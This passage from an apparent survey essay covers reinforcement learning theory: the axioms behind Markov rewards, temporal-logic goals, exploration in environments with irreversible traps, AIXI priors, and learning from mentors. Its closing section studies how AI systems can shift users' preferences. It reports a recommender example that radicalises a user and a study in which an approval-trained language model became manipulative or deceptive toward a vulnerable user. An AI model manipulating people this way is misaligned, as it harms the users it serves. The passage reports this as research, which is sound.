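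except that the multiplier m(t) can be any positive number. The reason is that putting *t* first leaves the ranking of futures unchanged, and two utility functions for the same ranking can differ only in their zero point and unit. The reward r(t) shifts the zero point and m(t) changes the unit.

A multiplier above 1 can make sense. If a second town of the same size joins the scheme, every later reward might count double, so the transition where it joins would have a multiplier of 2. Bowling and colleagues exclude this case by capping γ(t) at 1. They prove that without the cap, their fifth axiom is equivalent to memorylessness. An undiscounted sum of rewards requires a stronger axiom, which holds exactly when γ(t) is 1 for every transition.

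In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) objects to ranking histories, because people often judge what happened partly by what could have happened. A dry year may seem worse if the town had turned down an offer of water. Pitis therefore ranks prospects, each of which is everything that might follow from a given state under a given policy. The resulting formula is again a reward plus the discounted value of the future, but the ranking no longer has to judge each history in isolation.

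### Values on one scale

Some goals violate the original four axioms. For example, the town might want the highest expected farm income, provided that expected river flow meets a legal minimum.

| Plan | Income | Flow relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 3 | −1 |
| C | 0 | +1 |
| Coin toss between A and C | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Coin toss between B and C | 1.5 | 0 |

The town prefers A to B because B breaks the law. But it prefers the toss between B and C to the toss between A and C, because both tosses are legal and the first earns more. These preferences violate independence. Bowling and colleagues make the same point about constrained goals in general, citing an earlier argument by Csaba Szepesvári that a single reward usually can't replace a constraint.

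Absolute priorities violate continuity. If no income could justify any risk of running dry, then a gamble between high income and running dry is worse than a modest income with a secure supply at any risk above zero and better at zero risk, so no level of risk makes the two equally good. A reward function has to assign running dry a finite penalty. If that penalty is a million points, the agent will accept a one-in-a-million risk of running dry for any gain of more than one point.

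A reward signal can express some attitudes to risk but not others. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives a reward of 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses a reward of 0 or 1 itself. If the penalty on the variance of its total is large enough, it should choose the opposite of what it received, making the total always 1. They attribute the problem to the fifth axiom, since the agent has to remember the first reward, and they solve it by adding that reward to the state. But a variance penalty also violates the independence axiom. With a penalty of three times the variance, an even chance of 0 or 2 scores 1 − 3 = −2, which is lower than the score of a certain 0, even though the gamble can never turn out worse.

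Other kinds of caution can be expressed with a Markov reward. The entropic criterion, for example, gives a total reward *S* the utility (e^(θS) − 1)/θ, which satisfies the theorem's equation with γ(t) = e^(θr), where *r* is the step's original reward. If θ = −0.1, a year with an original reward of 1 gets a new reward of 0.95 and a discount factor of 0.905.

Completeness is the most disputed of the four. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that some values cannot be compared without saying in what respect. Happiness and justice may have no common measure, and it is unclear what unit could be used to compare a walk on the beach with breakfast. Suppose the new dam would flood an old cemetery. The town may judge neither the dam nor the cemetery better, and yet not think them equal. If they were equal, one extra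 day of water a year would make the dam the better choice, and it may not. A reward function cannot represent the two as incomparable, because whatever numbers the designer enters will fix how much water makes up for flooding the cemetery.

The reply is that the theorem describes what a designer accepts by writing down a Markov reward function, not what people value. The designer still has to decide whether that suits the goal. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan accept the theorem on these terms and recommend staying open to other ways of describing goals. This reply defends the theorem, but if some values really are incomparable, the reward hypothesis is still false. As Bowling and colleagues note, giving the agent several separate rewards can express more goals, but this means giving up at least one axiom. Someone then needs another way to choose when the rewards conflict.

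### Combining work and play

Even objectives that share a scale can be hard to combine if they have different discount factors. In Pitis's example, an agent chooses each day between work and play. Play gives a reward of 0.5 a day, with a discount factor of γ = 0.5 because its pleasure is mostly immediate. Work gives 0.3 a day, with γ = 0.9. The agent scores each plan under both objectives and adds the results.

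| Plan | Play | Work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play one day, then work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play two days, then work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start working tomorrow. But the agent faces the same choice tomorrow, so it plays again. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst plan in the table. Each objective has exponential discounting and would be time-consistent alone. The agent is inconsistent because it adds them with equal weights afresh each day.

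Pitis proves that no choice of fixed weights solves this in general. The proof assumes that each objective, and the combination, satisfies the four standard axioms and is time-consistent, and that two prospects that are equally good under every objective are equally good under the combination. The economist John Harsanyi had shown that such a combination must be a weighted sum with the same weights everywhere. If work has a discount factor of 0.9 and play has one of 0.5, two plans for tomorrow that are equally good for work can differ in the combined score only because of play, so a day's delay must multiply that difference by 0.5. For two plans that differ only in how good they are for work, the delay must multiply the difference by 0.9, so the combination would need both discount factors at once.

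Pitis solves this by letting each objective's weight shrink at its own rate over time. After the first day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has 0.9. Working from then on scores 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, while playing one more day first scores 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent keeps to its plan.

Some long-term goals require the agent to have memory. Suppose an agent is in the same state every day and can either work or play, and the best plan is to play on the first day and work afterwards. With Markov rewards, some best policy always takes the same action in the same state, so no Markov reward can rank this plan above both always playing and always working. In this example, counting the days is enough memory. If the discount factors depend on states and actions, the weights on the objectives depend on the path taken, and the agent has to keep a running number for each objective. The same applies to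 a machine that serves several people, such as a reservoir controller that serves both farmers who need water this season and a council that plans for decades.

Time consistency has its own drawback. After ten days, the first day's plan gives play only about 0.3 percent of its original weight relative to work, even though the agent may enjoy play as much on day 11 as it did on day 1. Pitis proposes a compromise called historical discounting, which blends the inherited weights with fresh ones. In a numerical test, the agent's tastes shifted over ten steps from wanting to play immediately to wanting one day of play in every ten. When the agent kept the first day's weights forever, it played once and then only worked, which was worth 3.200 by the first day's standards. With 90 percent inherited weights, it played once, worked for 14 days and then played every tenth day, which was worth 3.105.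 With no inherited weights, it played for the first five days, and the value fell to 2.635. In this example, giving later preferences considerable influence only slightly reduced the value by the first day's standards.

### Goals about the whole future

Some goals depend on an entire infinite future. "Always eventually refill the reservoir" means that at every date, another refill is still to come. No finite history can show whether this holds, because a drought might always end later and any refill might be the last. The goal is therefore not a ranking of finite histories.

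Linear temporal logic (LTL) can state such conditions exactly. Computer scientists have used it since the 1970s to specify how software should behave. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic: X for "at the next step", F for "eventually", G for "always" and U for "until". The symbol ¬ means "not".

| Formula | Meaning | When the outcome is known |
|---|---|---|
| ¬dry and X ¬dry | Not dry this year or next | After two years |
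| F full | Full at some time | On success, but possibly never on failure |
| G ¬dry | Never dry | On failure, but never on success |
| G F full | Full again and again, forever | Never |

The agent aims to maximise the probability that the formula comes true. LTL goals belong to a broader family, the ω-regular goals, which are the conditions that a machine with finitely many internal states can check while reading an endless sequence of events. One such machine, a Rabin automaton, accepts a sequence if it enters certain good states infinitely often and certain bad states only finitely often.

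In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) examine which of these goals an agent can learn with a guarantee. The usual standard is that the algorithm be "probably approximately correct". For any tolerance and any confidence level below 100 percent, it must find, with at least that confidence, a policy within that tolerance of the best. The number of samples it needs may grow with the size of the environment and with stricter tolerance and confidence requirements, but must not depend on the environment's unknown probabilities. They prove that an LTL goal meets this standard if and only if one can always tell within some fixed number of steps whether it has been achieved. "Not dry in the next 100 years" qualifies, but "never dry" and "always eventually refill" do not.

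Suppose an agent's goal is to fill a reservoir eventually, and it can open one of two valves each day. One valve has a small chance *p* of filling the reservoir, and the other has the same chance of wrecking it. Otherwise nothing happens. The agent isn't told which valve is which, so it can only guess until one of these rare events occurs. To identify the right valve with 90 percent confidence, it needs at least about 1,600 samples if *p* is one in a thousand, and 1.6 million if *p* is one in a million. Since *p* is unknown, no number of samples fixed in advance is enough, even if the agent can restart whenever the reservoir is wrecked.

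A discounted objective avoids this problem because it gives little weight to rewards that are likely to arrive late. Suppose γ = 0.95 a day, a full reservoir earns a reward of 1, and the right valve has a daily chance *p* of one in a million of filling it. That chance is worth only about 0.00002, so an agent that picks the wrong valve is still nearly optimal. Under "eventually full", the choice of valve decides between certain success and certain failure, however small *p* is.

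Yang and colleagues ran several published algorithms on a problem of this kind, lowering *p* from 0.1 to 0.001 and allowing up to 100,000 samples. The number of samples needed for a 90 percent chance of a near-optimal policy kept rising as *p* fell. A designer can still get a guarantee if they know a lower limit on the environment's probabilities or settle for a goal with a deadline.

### Goals with a deadline

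*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses deadlines in games where several agents learn at once. Each agent has a temporal goal for the episode and a minimum probability of achieving it. An automaton tracks events and gives a reward of 1 at the end if the goal has been achieved, so the expected reward equals the probability of success. Discounting can distort this if episodes may end early, because it favours quick successes over likely ones. Keeping the distortion below one percentage point in episodes of up to 100 steps requires a discount factor γ of about 0.9999, according to the paper's bound.

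They then freeze the learned policies and estimate the probabilities from fresh episodes. With 1,000 episodes, the 95 percent margin of error is 4.3 percentage points, whatever the environment's unknown probabilities are. They tested this on eight games with five training runs each, and for each game reported the agent and learning method that had done best in an earlier evaluation. In seven games, the lower end of the interval was above the required probability, which ranged from 10 to 90 percent. The exception was a harvesting game, where an agent needed at least an 80 percent probability of collecting an apple without any other player zapping it. It succeeded in 81.7 percent of episodes, but the interval ran from 77.4 to 86.0. That game's policies were also the least stable. Retraining one agent at a time while the others stayed fixed raised success probabilities by a total of 0.206, compared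 with at most 0.044 in the other games.

### Learning in the limit

An agent with no deadline for learning can still find the right policy eventually. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) shows this by translating every ω-regular goal into an average reward. The translation again requires memory. In the paper's example, a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. If rewards depend only on single moves, a car that visits once and then stays away forever has the same long-run average as a car that never visits. A reward machine can distinguish the two because it records whether the car has made no visits, one visit or more. It gives a reward of 1 per step while the count is one and 0 otherwise, so only a car that visits exactly once averages 1.

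The general construction must not reward idleness. Suppose the goal is to refill the reservoir infinitely often, and the agent can move freely between "full" and "low". If the machine gave a reward of 1 per step as long as the agent stayed in a region where it could achieve the goal, an agent that remained at "low" forever would receive the maximum reward without ever refilling. Le and colleagues therefore fix one route through each such region that achieves the goal, and give reward only while the agent follows it. The environment isn't known in advance, so the machine also records every transition seen so far and updates its routes when a new transition appears. This record can make the machine exponentially large. With this construction, any policy that maximises the average reward also maximises the probability of achieving the goal, and a nearly optimal policy for one is nearly optimal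 for the other.

To learn such a policy, their algorithm solves a series of discounted problems. Round *k* uses γ = 1 − 1/k, tolerates an error of 1/k and allows a failure probability of 1/k². The failure probabilities sum to less than 2, so with probability 1, only finitely many rounds fail. Because a finite environment has a Blackwell-optimal policy, every policy after some round is optimal for average reward. This does not contradict the result of Yang and colleagues, because nobody can calculate when that round will come, so an agent may already have an optimal policy without any way to confirm it.

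The algorithm of Le and colleagues also needs a simulator of the environment that it can sample repeatedly. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement for a narrower class of goals, so the agent can learn during one uninterrupted run. The class contains goals that a bad start cannot spoil. "Always eventually refill" belongs to it, because a future that satisfies this goal would still satisfy it if any number of dry years were added at the start. "Never dry again from some year onwards" belongs for the same reason, but "never dry" is excluded because a single dry year violates it.

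Their reward machine gives a reward of 1 each time the agent makes progress that the goal requires infinitely often. The agent can also reset the machine's internal record, at a penalty, without changing anything in the environment. Without this option, the record could get stuck. With the goal "eventually always full or eventually always not full", for example, the record may be fixed on one half of the goal when the agent would do better to pursue the other. The penalty has to be large enough that resetting forever is never worthwhile. In experiments in small environments, the method reliably found optimal policies without restarts, including in cases where earlier methods failed. With restarts, it took about as long to train as the earlier methods.

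Kazemi and colleagues also combine such a goal with an ordinary average reward, and their example shows a weakness in "always eventually". Suppose the town earns 1 in each year it doesn't refill and nothing in the two years a refill takes. An agent that refills after every *k* earning years averages k/(k + 2), which is 0.98 for *k* = 98, and it can always raise this average by waiting longer. The best policy makes the gaps grow without limit, so that it refills infinitely often and still averages 1. This satisfies the formula, but the town's droughts get longer and longer. If the town wants a refill at least every ten years, the goal has to include that limit. By the theorem of Yang and colleagues, the goal also needs an end date if the town wants a guarantee from a bounded number of samples.

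For goals like these, Kazemi and colleagues assume that an agent learning in a single life can get from any state of the environment to any other, so it can recover from any mistake. If one wrong release can destroy the dam for good, the assumption is false and their guarantee no longer applies.

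## What counts as doing well in an unknown world with irreversible mistakes

Suppose the town has chosen a reward, and one wrong release can destroy the dam for good. The controller starts without information about which releases are dangerous, so nobody can expect it to match an operator who knows the dam perfectly. The designer still needs a standard for its performance, and the usual standards give different ratings to an agent that makes a permanent mistake early on.

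A trap is a part of the environment that an agent cannot leave once it has entered. A simple example has two doors. One leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the other to a reward of 0. The agent has to choose a door at the first step without any information about which is which, and it cannot go back.

### How the standards judge a wrong choice

Regret is the expected reward that an agent loses over the first *m* steps compared with the best policy for the true environment. Learning theorists usually want it to be sublinear, so that regret divided by *m* shrinks to zero. A regret of √*m*, for example, is 100 after 10,000 steps and 1,000 after a million, so the average loss falls from 0.01 to 0.001 a step. An agent behind the wrong door has a regret of *m*, so its average loss stays at 1.

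Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, uses this example to show that no learner can guarantee sublinear regret in every environment. If an agent picks the left door with probability *p*, its expected regret is *pm* if the left door is bad and (1 − *p*)*m* if the right door is bad. At least one of these is *m*/2 or more.

Lattimore and Hutter proposed a weaker standard in 2011, called asymptotic optimality. It is based on the gap, at each step, between the discounted value of the agent's policy from then on and the best value any policy could achieve after the same history. Values are scaled so that a constant reward of 1 has value 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap shrinks to zero with probability 1 in every environment under consideration. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap so far shrinks to zero.

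For example, suppose an agent can press a button that gives a reward of 1 or a button that gives 0, and it presses the wrong one at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Its mistakes become rarer, with only 10 in the first 1,000 steps, so its average gap shrinks to zero. But the mistakes never stop, and with γ = 0.9 each one creates a gap of at least 0.1, so the agent meets the weak standard but not the strong one.

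An agent behind the wrong door satisfies both. From the second step on, no policy can collect more than 0, and the agent collects 0, so the gap is zero.

Two other standards consider many possible environments at once. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Going left and going right are both Pareto-optimal, because each does better than every other policy when its door is the good one. A policy is Bayes-optimal if it has the highest expected value under a prior, which gives each environment a probability before the agent has observed anything. If the prior gives the left door a 60 percent chance of being good, going left has an expected value of 0.6 and going right has 0.4, so going left is Bayes-optimal even if the right door turns out to be the good one.

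| Standard | What the agent is compared with | Verdict on the agent behind the wrong door |
|---|---|---|
| Sublinear regret | The best policy from the first step | Fails |
| Strong or weak asymptotic optimality | The best policy from the agent's present position | Passes |
| Pareto optimality | Other policies, environment by environment | Passes |
| Bayes-optimality | Other policies, averaged under the prior | Passes, unless the prior favoured the other door |

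Regret is the only one of these that always registers the mistake, but no agent can guarantee to keep it low.

### AIXI and its prior

Researchers have studied these standards most closely for AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate. It gives each one a prior weight of 2⁻ᵏ, where *k* is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it, so an environment with a 10-bit program gets about a thousand times the weight of one with a 20-bit program. AIXI updates these weights as it observes and always takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward. No computer can run it exactly, but Hutter expected it to be optimal in a universal sense, and it became a common theoretical ideal.

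The length of a program depends on the programming language. The choice of language hardly matters for pure prediction, because changing it adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that the choice can matter enormously for an agent that acts.

Their main construction is a "dogmatic" prior. It starts with any policy that a computer can follow, however poor, and adds an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows this policy but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent departs from it. If the prior makes this punishing environment 100 times as likely as the normal mixture of environments, departing is worth at most 1/101, or about 0.0099, because only the normal mixture can still give any reward. As long as the agent expects more than 0.01 from the policy, it never departs. Experience can't correct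 the prior, because the punishing environment and the normal mixture look identical to an agent that follows the policy.

If an agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, a policy that gets every third bit right averages 1/3, while random guessing would average 1/2. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior nevertheless keeps to this policy. Leike and Hutter also describe a prior that makes every policy equally good for agents with a finite lifetime. Under this prior, an unknown key scrambles the agent's actions and all keys are equally likely, so no action is better than any other.

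It is hard to state a rule that excludes such priors, although nobody would choose them on purpose and Leike and Hutter call the languages behind them unnatural. One idea is to require that the language can imitate an ordinary one with a short translation program. The dogmatic language in the example meets this requirement, since it needs only 7 extra bits. A designer could also limit the length of the translation in the other direction, but would then have to decide which language counts as ordinary.

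AIXI is always Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. But Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto-optimal, including one that does nothing. Any two different policies act differently after some history. Some computable environment reproduces that history and then gives a reward of 1 forever for the first policy's action and 0 forever for any other. The second policy does worse there, so it can't be at least as good everywhere.

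AIXI also falls short of asymptotic optimality, as Laurent Orseau proved in 2010, and this failure doesn't require a strange prior. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example that shows why, restated here with wells. An old well gives 0.5 a year. A new well gives nothing until some unknown year and 1 in every year after that. The agent assigns a 1/2 chance to the new well never flowing and a 1/4 chance to it flowing already, and its discount factor γ is 0.9. Trying the new well in the first year is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, which is more than 0.5, so the agent should explore. But if it tries in year 100 and finds the well dry, the chance that the well will ever flow falls to 1/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent never tries again. If the well starts to flow in year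 200, the agent collects only half of what it could from then on.

Leike and Hutter compared the standards for the class of all computable environments, and Leike's thesis extended the comparison a year later.

| Standard | Result for all computable environments |
|---|---|
| Best policy for the true environment | Requires knowing the environment in advance |
| Pareto optimality | Every policy has it |
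| Bayes-optimality | Depends on the prior |
| Strong asymptotic optimality | Impossible for deterministic policies |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | Possible with added exploration, but AIXI lacks it |
| Sublinear regret | Impossible, unless the agent can recover from mistakes |

"Legg-Hutter intelligence" measures an agent's average performance over all these environments, and maximizing it is the same as being Bayes-optimal. AIXI therefore gets the top score if the measure uses AIXI's own prior, but it can get nearly the lowest possible score if the measure uses another.

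Leike concludes that asymptotic optimality is the only standard on the list that is achievable, demanding and independent of a prior. The agent BayesExp achieves the weak form by exploring whenever its expected information gain is high enough, if its effective horizon grows more slowly than its age. A later agent, Inq, achieves the strong form by exploring at random times. But Leike and Hutter already doubted that asymptotic optimality was a good standard, because it requires BayesExp to take actions that, given its information, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

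### Exploring until something breaks

Cohen and colleagues formalised that doubt in a theorem about events, meaning anything that might happen to the agent, such as its destruction. An event stays accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan, followed for a fixed number of steps, would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. They proved that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. For weakly optimal agents, each event either happens or stops being accessible in a fixed share of steps.

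The proof first shows that such an agent has to try everything. Suppose it will follow some plan only five times, even though the opportunity keeps recurring. Another computable environment has looked exactly the same so far, but there, following the plan a sixth time brings the maximum reward forever. The agent's guarantee also covers that environment, where stopping after five tries would mean missing the maximum reward indefinitely. It therefore has to try a sixth time, and by the same argument a seventh, and so on forever. If each try has at least a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 1,000 tries is at most about 0.004 percent.

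This argument assumes that the agent's value in the true environment does not approach the maximum, which Cohen and colleagues call the "No Heaven" assumption. If the value did approach the maximum, the agent would have almost nothing to gain from trying anything further. The assumption is mild for most real tasks. BayesExp, Inq and a third agent that explores by acting on randomly sampled hypotheses are doomed even without it.

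Under the theorem, destruction could come after any length of time. The other possibility is that destruction becomes inaccessible, in which case Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its power before it could no longer destroy itself, whereas a chess program never had that ability and loses nothing. Readers who think a capable agent could be made permanently safe from itself will find "incapacitated" too strong.

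The theorem's most important condition is that the agent must succeed in *every* computable environment. The theorem does not apply if the designer can rule out environments where one more dangerous try leads to paradise. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He was right never to try, even though he might have been missing out ever since. Leike credits Toby Ord with the observation that the agent either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal.

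### Assuming that every mistake is recoverable

Most of the theory avoids the problem by assuming that the environment has no traps. In Leike's version, an environment is recoverable if an agent that behaves as badly as possible until some date and then switches to the best policy loses a share of the remaining value that shrinks to zero as the date gets later. If the environment is recoverable and the discount weights meet some conditions, a form of asymptotic optimality implies sublinear regret.

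With a fixed discount factor, recoverability is a stronger assumption than it sounds. Suppose the worst mistake empties the reservoir, which then takes 10 years to refill. At a yearly γ of 0.95, those years carry 40 percent of the total weight no matter when the mistake happens, so the loss never shrinks. The environment becomes recoverable only if the agent's effective horizon keeps growing, so that 10 years eventually carry little weight. But the horizon also has to grow more slowly than the agent's age. Under power discounting, horizon and age grow in proportion, and an agent could spend a constant share of its life exploring.

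Another way to remove traps is to restart the environment, or to define regret as if it had restarted. One such definition, described by Kosoy (2019) in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, divides time into episodes and compares the agent in each one with the best policy from the state that earlier episodes left behind. An agent that destroys the dam in the first episode then incurs no regret for it in the second. Kosoy points out that algorithms built to do well by such measures in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. This is acceptable in a simulator if the simulator includes everything that matters about the real dam.

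### Asking a mentor

The agent can also learn about dangerous actions from someone who already avoids them. At each step in Kosoy's method, the agent either acts itself or delegates to an advisor and observes what the advisor does and what follows. The advisor must never take an action that lowers the best achievable long-run value, so it never enters a trap, and in every state it must have at least some small probability of taking the Blackwell-optimal action. In the two-door example, the agent delegates the first step and ends up behind the good door.

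The agent begins with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor. It samples one according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor takes only safe actions. Otherwise the agent delegates the action to the advisor, and what it observes helps it eliminate hypotheses.

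Kosoy proves that as γ approaches 1, the agent loses a share of the achievable value at most proportional to the fourth root of 1 − γ, and the number of delegations grows at most in proportion to the inverse of that root. Once γ is high enough for the bounds to apply, making the horizon 10,000 times longer cuts the bound on the lost share to a tenth and multiplies the bound on delegations by only ten. The agent can also do much better than its advisor, who may choose the best action only rarely. But the bounds get more than 30 times looser when the number of hypotheses rises tenfold, and the true environment has to be one of those hypotheses.

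Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, considers every computable environment rather than a finite list. It explores only by deferring to a mentor, and it defers more often when it expects to learn more from watching. Its probability of deferring shrinks to zero, and in the limit it does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position.

Mentee was tested on a 10-by-10 grid in which each cell had a 20 percent chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Inq, BayesExp and the sampling agent explored until they fell into traps. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than those three agents and its mentor. It deferred to the mentor on about 7 percent of steps.

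Mentee's guarantee has the same limit as asymptotic optimality, since "the same position" could be inside a trap. Only its exploration is safe, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it could still destroy itself when acting on its own judgement if it generalises badly from what it has seen.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can ask a mentor for help. They score each round by the chance of avoiding catastrophe in it, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these chances. Small repeated risks lower a product much more than an average. For example, a controller with a 99.9 percent chance of getting through each day safely has less than a 3 percent chance of lasting ten years. They prove that in general an algorithm either asks the mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if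 the mentor's policy belongs to a family simple enough to learn in ordinary settings, where there are no catastrophes, both the regret and the rate of asking can shrink to zero.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this from survival to reward. The agent has no prior knowledge of the environment, never restarts, and may never see the same state twice. It uses what the mentor did in one state as a guide to similar states, though a worse guide the more the states differ. The agent mostly follows a standard learning algorithm and asks for help when its situation is unlike those it knows. Plaut and colleagues prove that both its regret and its number of questions are sublinear. They measure regret against what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state, so it includes the full loss from falling into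 a trap that the mentor would have avoided.

If *n* numbers describe a state, the bound on regret over *T* steps grows as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). Halving the bound on average regret therefore takes 16 times as many steps when *n* is 1, and about 4 million times as many when *n* is 10. A dam has more than ten relevant measurements, so its bound would fall even more slowly, though real systems might do better than a worst-case bound.

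All of these methods also need a suitable mentor. Surgery and driving have people with long records of avoiding disaster. But an engineer with 30 years of experience building dams meant to last a century may never have seen the mistake that shows up in year 80, so nobody can check that the engineer's habits are free of traps. A mentor doesn't have to recognise every danger. Cohen and colleagues note that people may avoid a complicated and harmful sequence of actions just because it is unfamiliar, even if they could not identify it as harmful. This is a reason to let the mentor act instead of asking them to veto the agent's plans.

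### Accepting dependence on a prior

Without a mentor, a designer can give up on a guarantee for every environment and build a Bayes-optimal agent with a prior that seems reasonable. Such an agent stops exploring when it judges the risk too high. This was a drawback for AIXI because it could miss a better option forever, but after proving their theorem, Cohen and colleagues call the behaviour reasonable.

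When mistakes are irreversible, the agent's prior determines choices that would otherwise depend on evidence. Suppose a town's dam yields 1 a year, and an untested way of running it would either raise the yield to 1.5 for good or destroy the dam. Trying it is worthwhile if the chance of success is above two thirds, whatever the discount factor. An agent designed with a prior of 60 percent never tries it, while one with a prior of 70 percent tries it at once. Both agents are Bayes-optimal, but the town never finds out if the first is wrong, and finds out that the second is wrong only after the dam is destroyed.

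Learning to predict well does not remove this dependence. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) extend AIXI to agents that treat themselves as part of the world they predict. These agents' predictions converge to the truth if their prior gives some weight to the universe they are in, and Meulemans and colleagues construct priors that do so while covering all computable universes. Ordinary AIXI has a similar guarantee for the results of its own policy, even with a dogmatic prior. An agent that never leaves its assigned policy learns to predict that policy's results accurately, but learns nothing about what the alternatives would have produced.

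## Whose judgement counts when people's preferences change

The standards in the previous section all score an agent with one fixed reward function. But people's preferences change, and a system that works with them for years can cause some of those changes. Even an agent that correctly predicts how its actions will change people's tastes needs an objective that specifies whose ratings to maximise.

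In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse if she ever asks for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant has to choose between her earlier and later wishes. The choice is harder if the assistant helped to change her mind, perhaps because it had learned that soothing her worries pleased her more than reminding her of them.

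### People as part of the environment

Their model is a Markov decision process in which the person has one of several reward functions at each step. The system's action affects both the state of the world and which reward function the person has next. A reward function is whatever a good method for learning the person's ratings would find at that moment, so it reflects beliefs and moods as well as values. A "self" is the person with one particular reward function. Each self can rate every step, including steps at which the person was, or will be, a different self.

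A situation is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal for every self the person could become. In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which make him a believer, or do nothing, in which case he keeps or returns to his original outlook.

| Who rates the action | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Believing Bob | −100 | 100 |

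No policy is best for both the original Bob and the believing Bob. Over ten steps, the original Bob rates constant inaction at 100 and constant influence at −1,000, while the believing Bob rates inaction at −1,000 and influence at 1,000.

Whether a system influences someone depends on what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues say that a policy influences a person if it changes the probabilities of the reward functions the person will have, compared with a system that does nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person. This includes side effects, so the system doesn't need to aim at changing anyone.

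It isn't obvious what "doing nothing" means for a real service. Researchers have compared social media feeds with chronological feeds, random recommendations and no platform at all. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites a randomised study from before the 2018 US election in which some people gave up Facebook. They followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. Compared with having no platform, Facebook was influencing them, but a comparison with a different feed might have given another answer.

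### Satisfaction as people feel it at each moment

One natural proposal is to have people rate each moment as they live through it. Carroll and colleagues call the sum of these ratings real-time reward. A recommender system trained on clicks over a long period maximises something close to this sum, because each click reflects the user's tastes at the time.

With Bob, the first act of influence scores −100 because the original Bob still rates it. Each later act scores 100. Over *H* steps, constant influence therefore scores 100*H* − 200, compared with 10*H* for inaction.

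| Steps | Inaction | Constant influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

From three steps onwards, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. His original self objects strongly, but that objection counts only once.

A defender of real-time reward could accept this, since if the numbers are right, Bob is more satisfied as a believer, and 800 is more than 100. Carroll and colleagues reply that the sum makes sense only if different selves rate things on a common scale, which philosophers dispute. They also give an example in which the policy with the higher sum is worse according to both selves. The original self rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and the changed self rates them at 25 and 20, so both prefer inaction. Over ten steps, inaction has a real-time reward of 50, while influencing the person for nine steps and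 then stopping has 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. But the original self rates the influencing policy at 5 and constant inaction at 50, and the changed self rates them at 205 and 250. Someone who thinks only the level of satisfaction matters can still prefer the 185, but the system would then be acting against the wishes of every self it serves.

Another possible repair is for the original Bob to object more strongly when more is at stake. Over ten steps, he would have to rate the first act of influence below −800 to win. But the believing Bob could then raise his own ratings to win again, and neither has a reason to stop.

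Some evidence suggests that training on approval leads to such behaviour. In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll (2024) described a later experiment that used reinforcement learning to make a safety-trained language model earn more thumbs-up ratings from users. The ratings rose, but in rare cases the model became manipulative or deceptive, including with a user whose stored profile mentioned a methamphetamine addiction. A test that used only typical conversations could easily miss behaviour that depends on who the user is.

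### Serving the initial preferences

If a person's later selves can't be trusted because the system may have shaped them, the designer can have the initial self rate every step. This is roughly what happens when a developer learns a user's preferences once and then trains a system to satisfy them over long interactions. With this initial reward, the system does not try to change the original Bob.

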